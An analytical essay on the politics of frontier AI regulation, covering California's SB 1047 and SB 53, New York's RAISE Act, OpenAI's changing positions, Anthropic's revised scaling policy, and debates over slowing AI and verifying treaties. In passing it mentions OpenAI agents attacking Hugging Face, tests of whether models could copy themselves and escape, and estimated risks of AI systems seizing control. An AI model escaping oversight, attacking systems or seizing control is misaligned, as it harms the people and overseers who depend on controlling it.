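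The vetoed bill was already a compromise. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) analyses a March 2024 version that would have created a state body to oversee the development of powerful models. In August, Wiener dropped the new regulator and the criminal penalties for false statements, and he narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic, which had asked for several of these changes, then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed it and said that the federal government should handle frontier safety.

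In his veto message, Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. He then convened a working group led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. In its June 2025 report, the group favoured transparency about safety practices, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and third-party assessment, but took no position on any particular bill.

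An analysis for the California Assembly describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations, and as "much narrower than its predecessor", SB 1047. Wiener said that SB 1047 had been mainly about liability, while SB 53 was mainly about transparency.

But SB 53 does little to meet the objection in the veto message. It too covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its revenue test exempts smaller developers from most of the duties. If small but dangerous models had been Newsom's main concern, he would have had the same reason to veto SB 53. The clauses that were dropped, on liability, shutdown and audits, were ones that industry had fought. A defender of Newsom could reply that people expect less protection from a transparency law, so it is less likely to give them a false sense of security, and that it produces the evidence he had said was missing. That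 is a fair defense of the reporting duties, but it doesn't explain why the coverage got narrower.

In July 2025, Wiener's bill still required yearly audits starting in 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement in September. The expert working group had favoured outside assessment, so its advice doesn't explain the removal. Nobody had produced new evidence against audits that summer, so the most likely reason is that keeping them would have lost the bill votes or the governor's signature.

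The bill's backers had not obviously changed their aims. The California Legislature's analysis *Artificial intelligence models* lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as sponsors, and the first two had also sponsored SB 1047. They asked for less the second time, and the bill became law. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI.

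The federal climate partly helped supporters of California's SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that, in his signing statement, Newsom defended state action "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". The Senate had struck down a proposed moratorium on state AI laws less than three months earlier, which left California free to act. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) nevertheless paired safety with innovation throughout, including in its title. Newsom could therefore present himself as filling a federal gap without appearing to oppose the industry.

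A developer can comply with a transparency law by publishing an undemanding safety framework and following it, a weakness that the drafters of SB 1047 had tried to avoid. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for the new laws and kept its own Responsible Scaling Policy separate. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi takes this as proof that a company can prepare one document for the law and another "for real". Anthropic says it wants the Responsible Scaling Policy to stay focused on the most serious risks and not to expand with every legal obligation. Both explanations could be true, and the separation would be harmless if the legal document were the stricter one, but nothing in SB 53 ensures that.

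### A first step or a substitute

Supporters of modest laws often hope that stronger ones will follow. Legislators in a second state can copy the first law's definitions, companies already have staff who write the required reports, and opponents can no longer credibly predict disaster if the first law has done no visible damage. But a modest law can also make stronger ones harder to pass, because companies can argue that the existing law is enough.

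New York's experience fits the second possibility better. Its legislature approved the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California passed SB 53, so SB 53 can't have cleared the way for that vote. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as mirroring the New York bill. But the New York bill was stronger in at least two respects. It prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

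Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. California's law had given Hochul and the companies a ready-made compromise, and the amendments brought New York's act much closer to it. They removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, which is shorter than California's, and added an oversight office in its financial regulator. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

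Illinois' SB 315 is better evidence for the hopeful view because it provides for audits from 2028, the duty California's legislators had removed. A drafter who starts from an established transparency law has only one new duty to defend. But public concern about AI was rising at the same time, so the Illinois bill might have included audits even if Newsom had vetoed SB 53 too.

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in the state's AI law every year, including what counts as a frontier model, and recommend changes. This makes the law easier to keep up to date, but recommending new definitions is a much weaker measure than requiring a model to be shut down.

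The experience of the three states suggests that a modest law makes similar laws easier to pass. It is less clear whether it does the same for much stronger laws. A fair test would compare a state that seriously attempted licensing after passing a transparency law with a similar state that attempted it with no earlier law.

### OpenAI and permission to release

Companies change their positions more easily than legislatures do, and they don't have to publish amendments. Sam Altman supported licensing in May 2023 and called prior approval "disastrous" in May 2025. The two statements were about somewhat different things, so the change is less of a reversal than it appears.

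In 2023, Altman proposed an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and audits by independent experts. He asked the senators to spare smaller companies and open-source projects. In 2025, he was asked about requiring companies to get government approval before they release AI systems. He did not reject audits or standards in his answer, nor was he asked to.

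The two statements still conflict on the main point. A licence that the government can refuse is a form of prior approval, so Altman was calling the core of his earlier plan disastrous, at least for model releases. He could have distinguished between licensing a few extremely capable systems and requiring approval for every product, but he did not do so when he spoke to the senators.

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). This was a change from relying on voluntary promises, but mandatory rules need not include licensing. A company can support duties to report incidents and hire an auditor while opposing any requirement to get permission. The 2026 statement is therefore compatible with Altman's 2025 testimony, and it did not restore the 2023 proposal.

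OpenAI has favored national rules more consistently than strict ones. It argued for national rules when it opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in March 2025 it asked the Trump administration to protect AI companies from a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI wanted "federal regulation" in 2023, 2024 and 2026, but that phrase doesn't show how its support for strict rules changed.

At each date OpenAI's position suited both the political climate and its own commercial interests. In 2023 senators of both parties liked the idea of an agency, and OpenAI was far enough ahead that, as critics said at the time, a licence might have burdened its challengers more than itself. By May 2025 the Senate committee was chaired by Ted Cruz, who was hostile to regulation, and OpenAI had strong competitors, including the Chinese company DeepSeek. In September 2026 OpenAI was under pressure over its agents' attack on Hugging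 Face, while states were writing their own laws. OpenAI may also have sincerely changed its mind, since people learned a good deal about AI in those years. The public statements don't show which explanation is right, because each would have led to roughly the same positions at the same times.

### Anthropic's conditional promise

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied each set of safeguards to a specified level of dangerous capability. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, said this "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic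 harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on 24 February 2026. It still describes the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk low, but it presents them as recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) named three difficulties that had together worked against the old policy. One was that the capability levels had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies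 finish. The company had applied the stricter safeguards anyway as a precaution. But it had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, and a developer can't make that case well if it is unsure whether its own model has crossed the threshold.

Another difficulty was "an anti-regulatory political climate". Anthropic wrote that governments had moved slowly, that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety had yet to gain much traction at the federal level. It still called effective government involvement necessary and achievable, but a long-term project.

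The safeguards that Anthropic introduced in May 2025 had proved feasible at a reasonable cost, but the more demanding ones for more capable models might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. According to the report, RAND's highest security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

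Only one of these reasons is about political feasibility. Ambiguous thresholds are a scientific problem and would have caused problems for the old policy under any government. The highest security level is technically infeasible for now. A more favourable political climate would have eased both problems without removing them, because a regulator could have decided the ambiguous cases and security agencies could have helped with the defences.

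Anthropic considered keeping the old structure and defining the higher safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them, but rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. It could also have kept the pause commitment and stopped work if it ever reached a level it couldn't make safe. In the policy, Anthropic argues against this by describing a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the others.

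This argument holds only if rivals would carry on at much the same speed after the careful company stopped, and if the company's presence at the frontier would reduce risk by more than its competition adds. According to the policy, the situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic gave up the commitment because of a forecast, before anyone had tested whether a pause by one company would lead others to slow down.

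### What replaced the pause

For each dangerous capability, the new policy lists Anthropic's own plans in one column and its recommendations for all developers in another. For AI that could automate research, for example, Anthropic recommends that developers show that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal their models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to do security research, monitor its internal work and test its models' behaviour, and says that it can't by itself guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

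Anthropic uses two kinds of document to hold itself to its plans. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap contains public, nonbinding goals, and the company grades its own progress on them. Its Risk Reports, published every three to six months, must explain how dangerous its models are and why it decided to go ahead. A report requires review by outside experts only if it covers a model that could dramatically speed up important research and its public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need.

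Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and a clear lead over everyone else, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has the lead. If all competitors with such models can show strong safety measures, it will delay until it matches them. It makes no promise to delay in a close race where at least one rival is careless, although that is the situation the collective action argument describes.

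Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Anthropic (2026) lists the changes up to May with their dates, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026) covers those made in July.

- Version 3.1, in April, made it explicit that the company remains free to pause in situations the policy doesn't cover. The text now says that it "would strongly consider" doing so.
- Version 3.2, also in April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to choose Anthropic's board, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.
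- Version 3.3, in May, rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The earlier text asked whether a model could significantly help a team of experts, and the new one asks whether it could replace scarce specialists. The harm in question also changed, from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable or worse.
- Version 3.4, in July, redefined the threshold for automated research once more and reduced the guaranteed audience for completely unredacted Risk Reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

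The repeated redrafting of the research threshold supports Anthropic's complaint about ambiguity, and the company says the threshold has been hard to define in practice. The redrafting is weaker support for dropping the pause, because a company that finds a threshold hard to define can still promise to stop when it is in doubt.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early. Non-binding goals like those in the Roadmap can apparently produce results, at least when they don't require the company to forgo a product.

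### Competition or climate

Many critics thought competition was the real explanation. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had told *Time* that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor gave the same motive in its headline, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls that explanation oversimplified but not wrong. He argues that people had relied on the old promises, and that breaking them makes future agreements harder, both between companies and with governments. He also credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to choose between the promise and a model.

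Competition and the political climate are more closely linked than this dispute suggests. A company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals, and a law that bound all of them would remove most of that disadvantage. In February 2026, the climate gave Anthropic little reason to expect such a law soon, so it expected that any pause would be one it made alone, which competition made it unwilling to do. The critics are right that the competitive motive would have existed under any government, but Anthropic could have kept its promise with less harm to its competitive position if the government had been about to regulate every company.

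Researchers at GovAI, a research organisation in Oxford, reached a mixed verdict in their analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They conclude that honesty about constraints is better than commitments that a company won't keep. They welcome the Risk Reports but note that these still depend largely on what the company chooses to report, and they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

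If the climate had been the main obstacle, Anthropic should have become bolder as the climate improved, and events later in the year partly tested this. In October, after the summer's incidents, its updated Roadmap said that rules against releasing dangerous models might need to be combined with measures on the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). On 30 November, four weeks after the midterm elections, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident had prompted the delay. The company would also wait 14 days before using a frontier model in research on its successors. *Anthropic is pausing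 the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) adds that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had said in February that it could not promise to slow down on its own, but it had kept the right to pause, so this short unilateral delay was consistent with its position. But it, like the pauses of that summer, weakens the claim that competition makes any unilateral slowdown too damaging to the company that does it.

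The political climate may not have caused the delay, because Anthropic's competitive position had also improved. In September, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A delay is easier for a company in the lead, and the February policy already included a promise of more caution from a company with a clear lead. The political climate and Anthropic's position improved within the same few months, so either could explain the delay.

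### Adapting, campaigning and waiting

When the climate makes a measure infeasible, its supporters have three main choices. They can adapt the measure, as Wiener did. They can try to change the climate, as Public First did when it spent money on the midterms. Or they can prepare the measure and wait, as Vannevar Bush and James Conant in effect did with international inspections of atomic energy.

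Whether adaptation pays depends largely on what the weaker measure does to the stronger one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strong law is worth 10 units, a modest one is worth 1, and without the modest law the strong one has a 30% chance of passing within five years. Waiting is then worth 0.30 × 10 = 3. If the modest law passes now, and the strong one later replaces it with probability p, the result is worth

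10p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + 9p

Accepting the modest law is worth more than the 3 units expected from waiting as long as p, the chance of the strong law passing afterward, is above about 22%. An advocate should therefore accept the modest law if that chance stays at 30%, and refuse it if legislators will consider the matter closed and the chance falls to 15%. If the modest law is worth 3 units instead of 1, accepting it is never worse than waiting, because it alone provides as much as waiting would. People who disagree about SB 53 may therefore disagree about how much transparency achieves, or about what legislators will do next.

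The figures don't account for the time before the strong law passes. Waiting is worse if serious harm could happen in the next few years, and someone has to pay for the preparation. It is more attractive if a focusing event seems likely and a draft is ready. A draft could start from Anthropic's column of industry recommendations or from the "regulatory ladder" in its Roadmap, a planned set of policies that become stricter as the risk increases.

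People who campaign to change the political climate can lose the access they need to adapt policies to it. Separate organisations can divide the two jobs, but a single company or senator has more difficulty doing both. Amodei tried to do both in his November essay. He announced the delay, praised the White House accord and asked for much stronger laws. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists his proposals, which include government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build its successor. Representative Greg Casar replied that blog posts were nice but laws were better, and that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

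### Politics, persuasion or self-interest

A person who replaces one demand with another may have adapted to politics, changed their mind or followed their own interests. The new demand often looks the same in all three cases, but each explanation predicts different statements and actions afterward.

Someone who has only adapted to the political climate should still be willing to call the stronger measure better. Anthropic does this in its policy by setting the industry recommendations next to its own plans and acknowledging the gap. Altman did not do so in his 2025 testimony. If he still privately favoured licensing, he could have said that it was desirable but could not pass. Instead, he called prior approval disastrous. This suggests that his views or interests had changed, though he may also have been trying to please the committee.

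Asking someone directly what they would want without the constraint can help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely. The first reason would largely disappear if those states stopped too, but the others would not. In his reply to the essay, thezvi asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. If he would, his objection is about feasibility, and a verifiable treaty should change his position. If he would not, a better political climate won't change his position, and advocates of a pause would do better to argue with him about safety and benefits.

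Self-interest is the hardest of the three to identify. As with signatures on open letters, a useful guide is how much someone gives up, and by this measure the six-week delay is stronger evidence of sincerity than the essay that announced it. But Amodei openly tries to make responsible behaviour profitable. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, so that those companies would copy the practices. If this works, a safety measure can be both sincere and profitable, so profit isn't evidence for or against sincerity. Cases in which safety and profit conflict are more informative. For instance, a limit on the whole industry's pace might protect the leading company, so Anthropic's support for one would be more convincing if it continued after a rival had overtaken it.

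Anthropic gave up its pause commitment because rivals would not be bound to pause too and because the political climate made a law unlikely. If Congress passes a law that binds every leading developer, and foreign competitors are not close behind, neither reason will apply. Anthropic could then restore the commitment or explain why the difficulty of measuring dangerous capabilities is reason enough by itself to leave it out.

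## When calling a measure infeasible helps keep it so

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause partly because it expected its rivals to carry on, and its rivals could read the announcement. When a company sees a cautious competitor predict that nobody will stop, it has one more reason to carry on, and doing so makes the prediction look correct.

### A healthy bank and a rumour

The sociologist Robert Merton named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). A self-fulfilling prophecy is a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. Merton gives the example of an invented bank in 1932 that is sound until a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. They rush to withdraw their money, and the bank collapses because no bank can repay everyone at once. The depositors then think they were right. Merton also describes two nations that believe war between them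 is inevitable. Each arms itself in response to the other's preparations until war breaks out.

A prophecy can also defeat itself, which Merton calls a "suicidal prophecy". If enough voters hear that Congress will never regulate AI, they may elect people who will. So a pessimistic forecast can make the outcome it predicts more or less likely, depending on who hears it.

A self-fulfilling prophecy is easier to suspect than to demonstrate. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, asks what would have happened if people had believed something else. The belief helped to cause the outcome if the outcome would have been different, and was merely accurate if not. The people involved usually can't tell these cases apart, because events confirm the belief in both.

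Merton's own example does badly on this test. Biggs reviews work by economic historians on American banks in the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932, in which Merton set his story. The banks that failed had been weaker beforehand than those that survived, and there is little evidence that runs often destroyed solvent banks. Large depositors, who knew more about banks' finances, tended to leave their money in the sound ones. Similarly, experimenters have raised pupils' test results by giving teachers false expectations of them, but teachers' ordinary expectations are mostly accurate. Self-fulfilling prophecies do occur, but they seem to be less common than their fame suggests. Anyone who says that pessimism about AI governance is self-fulfilling needs evidence that more optimism would have changed something.

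### Two worlds that look the same from inside

A small model with invented numbers shows what that evidence would have to establish. Suppose that 100 people could work on some measure. Each of them values its success at 100, and working on it would cost each of them 10 in time and reputation. They work on it only if the chance of success times 100 is more than 10, so they need a chance above 10%. The chance in turn depends on the share of them who work on it, s:

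P = 0.02 + 0.30 × s

If nobody works on the measure, its chance is 2%, which is worth 2 to each person, so nobody starts. If everybody works on it, the chance is 32%, which is worth 32, so nobody wants to leave. Both situations are stable, and people in either one would be right about the measure's chance. The tipping point is about 27%, the share s of people working on the measure at which 0.02 + 0.30s equals 0.10. If 20 people start, the chance is only 8% and they give up, but if 30 start, it is 11% and the others join.

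With 0.05 in place of 0.30, the measure's chance is only 7% even if all 100 people work on it. That chance is worth 7 and costs 10, so the pessimists are right whatever anyone does. The hopeful outcome is possible only if everyone's combined effort would add more than eight percentage points to the chance.

When nobody is working on the measure, its chance of success is 2% in both worlds. An experienced official who says "2%" may therefore be exactly right without helping a funder tell which world they are in. As with the experts' forecasts discussed earlier, past results don't help much, because a measure that nobody attempts fails in both worlds. Optimists and pessimists often argue about the 2%, which they could agree on, when they really disagree about how much difference effort would make.

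This trap is different from the one in Granovetter's threshold model, where people kept quiet because too few others had spoken. Here, a poll revealing everyone's opinion would not help, because the measure is not worth working on while nobody else does. Somebody who paid the costs of the first 27 people could tip the group in the first world, but in the second world those people would leave when the money ran out.

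The model rests on the doubtful assumption that people decide whether to work on a measure by asking whether it will probably succeed. Perhaps they should ask what their own work would add. One more worker raises the chance of success by 0.3 percentage points, which is worth only 0.3 to that worker, so a strictly selfish person would never join. But a funder who asks applicants "Will this ever pass?" does follow the model's rule, as does a researcher who avoids lost causes to protect their career.

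### Grace's complaint

In December 2022, three months before the pause letter, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) that many people around her believed AI might kill everyone, yet they hardly discussed slowing it down. In her view, they had dismissed the idea without much thought. She leaned towards thinking that some slowdown would be good but said she could go either way. She mainly asked people to consider it.

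She collected the reasons they gave her. Some were about feasibility: nobody can coordinate the whole world, some countries are hard to talk to, most people will never believe in the danger, and regulators don't understand the technology. Other people thought a slowdown would do harm even if they could get one, because it would hold back the careful companies and let reckless ones win, or postpone a technology that could protect humanity from other disasters. Some thought safety research works best just before dangerous AI arrives, so time gained earlier is worth little. People in AI safety also had friends in the AI companies, and campaigning against their friends' work felt like betrayal.

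Grace objects most strongly to what she sees as unequal standards of ambition. The same community had spent about fifteen years trying to design a superintelligence that would be reliably good. Its members agreed that this was extraordinarily difficult and took that as a reason to work harder. But when someone suggested persuading people not to build the dangerous version, they dismissed the idea as too hard. She calls this a "can't do attitude" and thinks the same attitude towards technical safety would have ended that field in 2005.

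She also argues that people can restrain a valuable technology. By her account, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Biologists themselves organised a moratorium on some genetic experiments. Countries with very different cultures have almost entirely stayed away from cloning people or editing their genes, without any explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Even where nobody objects to a technology, the incentive to develop it can be surprisingly weak. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

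These examples refute the claim that people always build whatever is profitable. They don't show how often restraint works, because her list leaves out the failed attempts. Most of them also differ from AI in how much power they offer. A country that cloned people would gain little power over its neighbours, while many officials think a country with the best AI would gain a lot. Nuclear weapons, also on her list, are a closer comparison, and the United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of them before cutting back.

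One fair defence of the unequal standards is that a few dozen researchers can work on a technical problem without anyone's permission, while a slowdown needs the consent of companies and governments that expect to gain by going ahead. Another is that failed advocacy can do more damage than failed research. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom Grace quotes, expected a campaign for regulation to fail and to turn AI researchers against the people who worried about safety. Grace replies that many AI researchers share the worry (the median respondent in surveys gave a 5–10% chance that AI would destroy humanity) and that people outside the safety community could do the campaigning. On relations with researchers, events so far fit her view better than his, since employees of the AI companies published the letter about pacing in July 2026.

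Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety as a field, was more pessimistic. He wrote that if the leading laboratories stopped, another would reach the same point perhaps a year later. Grace doesn't deny that a delay might last only a couple of years, but she thinks that would be worth a good deal, because safety research would continue, governments would change, and public opinion can move quickly, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the pandemic. So they disagree more about whether a short delay is worth having than about what people could achieve.

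Grace acknowledges that her description of her colleagues is an impression of one part of a large community. Holly Elmore's *Overton window shift amnesia* gives a second recollection from nearly the same place. Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. When she started organising it in 2023, she asked AI safety experts in Berkeley about a pause, and they told her it was all but impossible, technically and politically. When she pointed to polls showing public support, they answered that voters didn't care enough about the subject and that human extinction was too strange an idea for a mass movement. By mid-2026, she could quote Mitt Romney, the former Republican presidential candidate, calling the risk of extinction from AI the country's most urgent priority.

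Elmore's account is useful testimony that some experts discouraged a campaign because they thought it couldn't succeed, but it doesn't prove they were wrong. She is a campaigner recalling people she doesn't name, and her own theme is how badly people remember what they used to think. Her evidence is strongest against the claim that extinction was too strange for politicians to mention, and weakest on the pause itself, since no government has required one. Her story also fits the self-fulfilling account imperfectly, because the experts' pessimism didn't stop her and opinion moved anyway.

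### Whether there is a race

People who think a slowdown is infeasible most often point to China. If the United States stops, they say, China will win. Grace examines this argument with a simple game in which two players choose whether to build powerful AI. Building costs 1. A player who builds alone takes 10 from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of a disaster in which both players lose 10 and nobody takes anything. Your expected results are:

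| | Rival builds | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You wait | −10 | 0 |

You do better by building if your rival builds, because −6 is better than −10, and by waiting if your rival waits. So the game again has two stable outcomes, and each player's choice depends on what they expect the other to do. In an ordinary arms race, by contrast, each side gains by building regardless of what the other does.

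With these payoffs, whatever the rival does, building is better if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and waiting is better if it is above 90%. But they make extinction no worse than losing to a rival. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 instead of 10, the 45% threshold falls to about 8%. Waiting can therefore be the better choice even for a government that isn't very pessimistic about AI, provided its rival waits too.

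The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, builds on Grace's argument in a 2026 essay about restraint. He thinks predictions of betrayal can be self-fulfilling, because a government that is sure its rival will race has a good reason to race. But he adds that a government that doesn't believe in the danger will build regardless of what it expects others to do, and won't want an agreement. The prospects for restraint therefore depend on what officials in Washington and Beijing believe about the risk, as well as about each other.

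Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, made a similar argument about actual politics in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argued that American talk of a race to superintelligence went well beyond the evidence that China's government was taking part in one, and that such talk could create the race it described. People also cite the race to argue against regulation at home, as Altman's 2025 Senate hearing showed, and this gives companies a motive to exaggerate it.

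The rivalry is real, though. China's government published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. DeepSeek's founder has said that his company is trying to build AI with general human abilities, and Alibaba's chief executive has talked about superintelligence. Some of this could be a response to American behaviour, since a country that can't buy foreign chips will try harder to make its own. But the 2017 plan came years before the current talk of superintelligence. Probably the two countries do compete over chips, markets and military uses of AI, while the evidence for a state-led Chinese race to superintelligence is much weaker. An official who accepts that the countries are competing can easily come to assume that China's government is racing to build superintelligence.

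Both sides of this dispute can find a warning in the Cold War, which showed the danger of believing in a race that doesn't exist and of trusting an agreement that nobody can check. Around 1960, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build more. The Soviet Union turned out to have only a handful. But in the 1970s the Soviet Union joined a treaty against biological weapons and then ran an enormous secret programme to make them. It could do this, as Carlsmith notes, because the treaty had no effective system of verification.

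### Checking an agreement

Pessimism about a measure can also discourage the research that could make it feasible. If researchers expect no treaty, for example, they have little reason to work out how inspectors would enforce one, and officials can then say that a treaty is infeasible because nobody could enforce it.

Detailed public proposals came late. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training. Inspectors would read the records from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a matching training history. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and at Oxford published broader surveys of possible methods in 2024 and 2025.

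But the research may have started late simply because, until a few years earlier, hardly anyone had trained a model large enough to be worth a treaty. Much of the later research also appeared while the US government was turning against international rules, which is hard to explain if researchers only study what they expect governments to adopt. Nobody seems to have asked researchers or funders why they didn't start sooner. Doubts about treaties probably held the work back somewhat, but the evidence for this is weak.

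Governments studied how to verify a ban on nuclear tests before they had agreed to one. Western and Soviet experts met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss how to detect explosions, and the United States then paid for a large programme of research on telling underground tests from earthquakes. The 1963 treaty still left out underground tests, partly because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections. A treaty covering all tests wasn't agreed until 1996, and it has never entered into force. Seismologists had made a full ban easier to verify decades before the 1996 treaty, but this wasn't enough to bring about political agreement.

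By 2026, the case for checking large data centres was fairly good in theory. Carlsmith points out that only a few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, and that frontier training needs big buildings and a lot of electricity. Engineers have proposed chips that report their location, limits on which other chips they can connect to, and records that show what a training run did. But rival governments are not publicly known to have used such methods to inspect each other's AI development, so nobody can say how well they would work against a state determined to cheat.

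Better algorithms are much harder to detect than chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10% of the leader's computing power would need 3.3 halvings (2^3.3 ≈ 10), or a little over two years, to catch up with a leader who has stopped. A project with 1% would need 6.6 halvings, or about four and a half years. Algorithmic progress would probably slow during a pause, since researchers need chips for their experiments, though AI systems that do research could speed it up again. Carlsmith concludes that a large group of countries could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous development for at least a few years, but has serious doubts that they could do so for decades.

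Letting development continue safely under an agreement may be harder still. Inside one country, a company can show its secrets to a regulator who approves or rejects its next model. An international inspectorate would probably include Chinese staff, and American officials would assume anything those staff saw would reach Beijing. The countries could share everything, which the leading country would strongly oppose, or ban all further development, which would give up the benefits of new systems and limit the safety research that the pause is supposed to allow. Carlsmith mentions AI-assisted checks and more neutral inspectors as possible solutions but doesn't claim either would work.

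Most of these problems are technical, so research could show whether they have solutions. A government can fund such research without believing that a treaty is likely. It would learn whether one of the standard objections is true, and the answer would also be useful to opponents of a treaty.

### Preparing for low political will, or trying to raise it

Carlsmith thinks the main thing missing is widespread political will, and that people judge what is possible too much by the politics of the moment. He is more optimistic about domestic rules than international ones, but he thinks governments may behave very differently once AI visibly changes people's lives.

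Other people take low political will as their starting point. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts strategies by how much of it they need:

- Plan A relies on strong international cooperation, which buys about ten years for safety work.
- Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years.
- Under Plan C, the leading AI company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety.
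- Plan D has a small team inside a company doing what it can with little support.
- In Plan E hardly anyone makes an effort, so the remaining task is to increase political will.

One researcher tentatively puts the risk that AI systems seize control at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. Nobody can check these estimates yet. He advises people to work mainly on improving Plans C and D.

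The same numbers can support the opposite advice. Moving from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk by 38 percentage points, so a campaign that made Plan A one point more likely, at the expense of Plan D, would reduce the overall risk by 0.38 points. Suppose Plan D has a 50% chance of happening, and a safety team could lower the risk under it from 45% to 44%. That would reduce the overall risk by 0.5 points, which is more than the campaign would achieve. But the campaign would reduce it more if it could make Plan A two points more likely for the same money. Someone who thinks political will can't be changed implicitly assumes that the campaign would add nothing to Plan A's chances.

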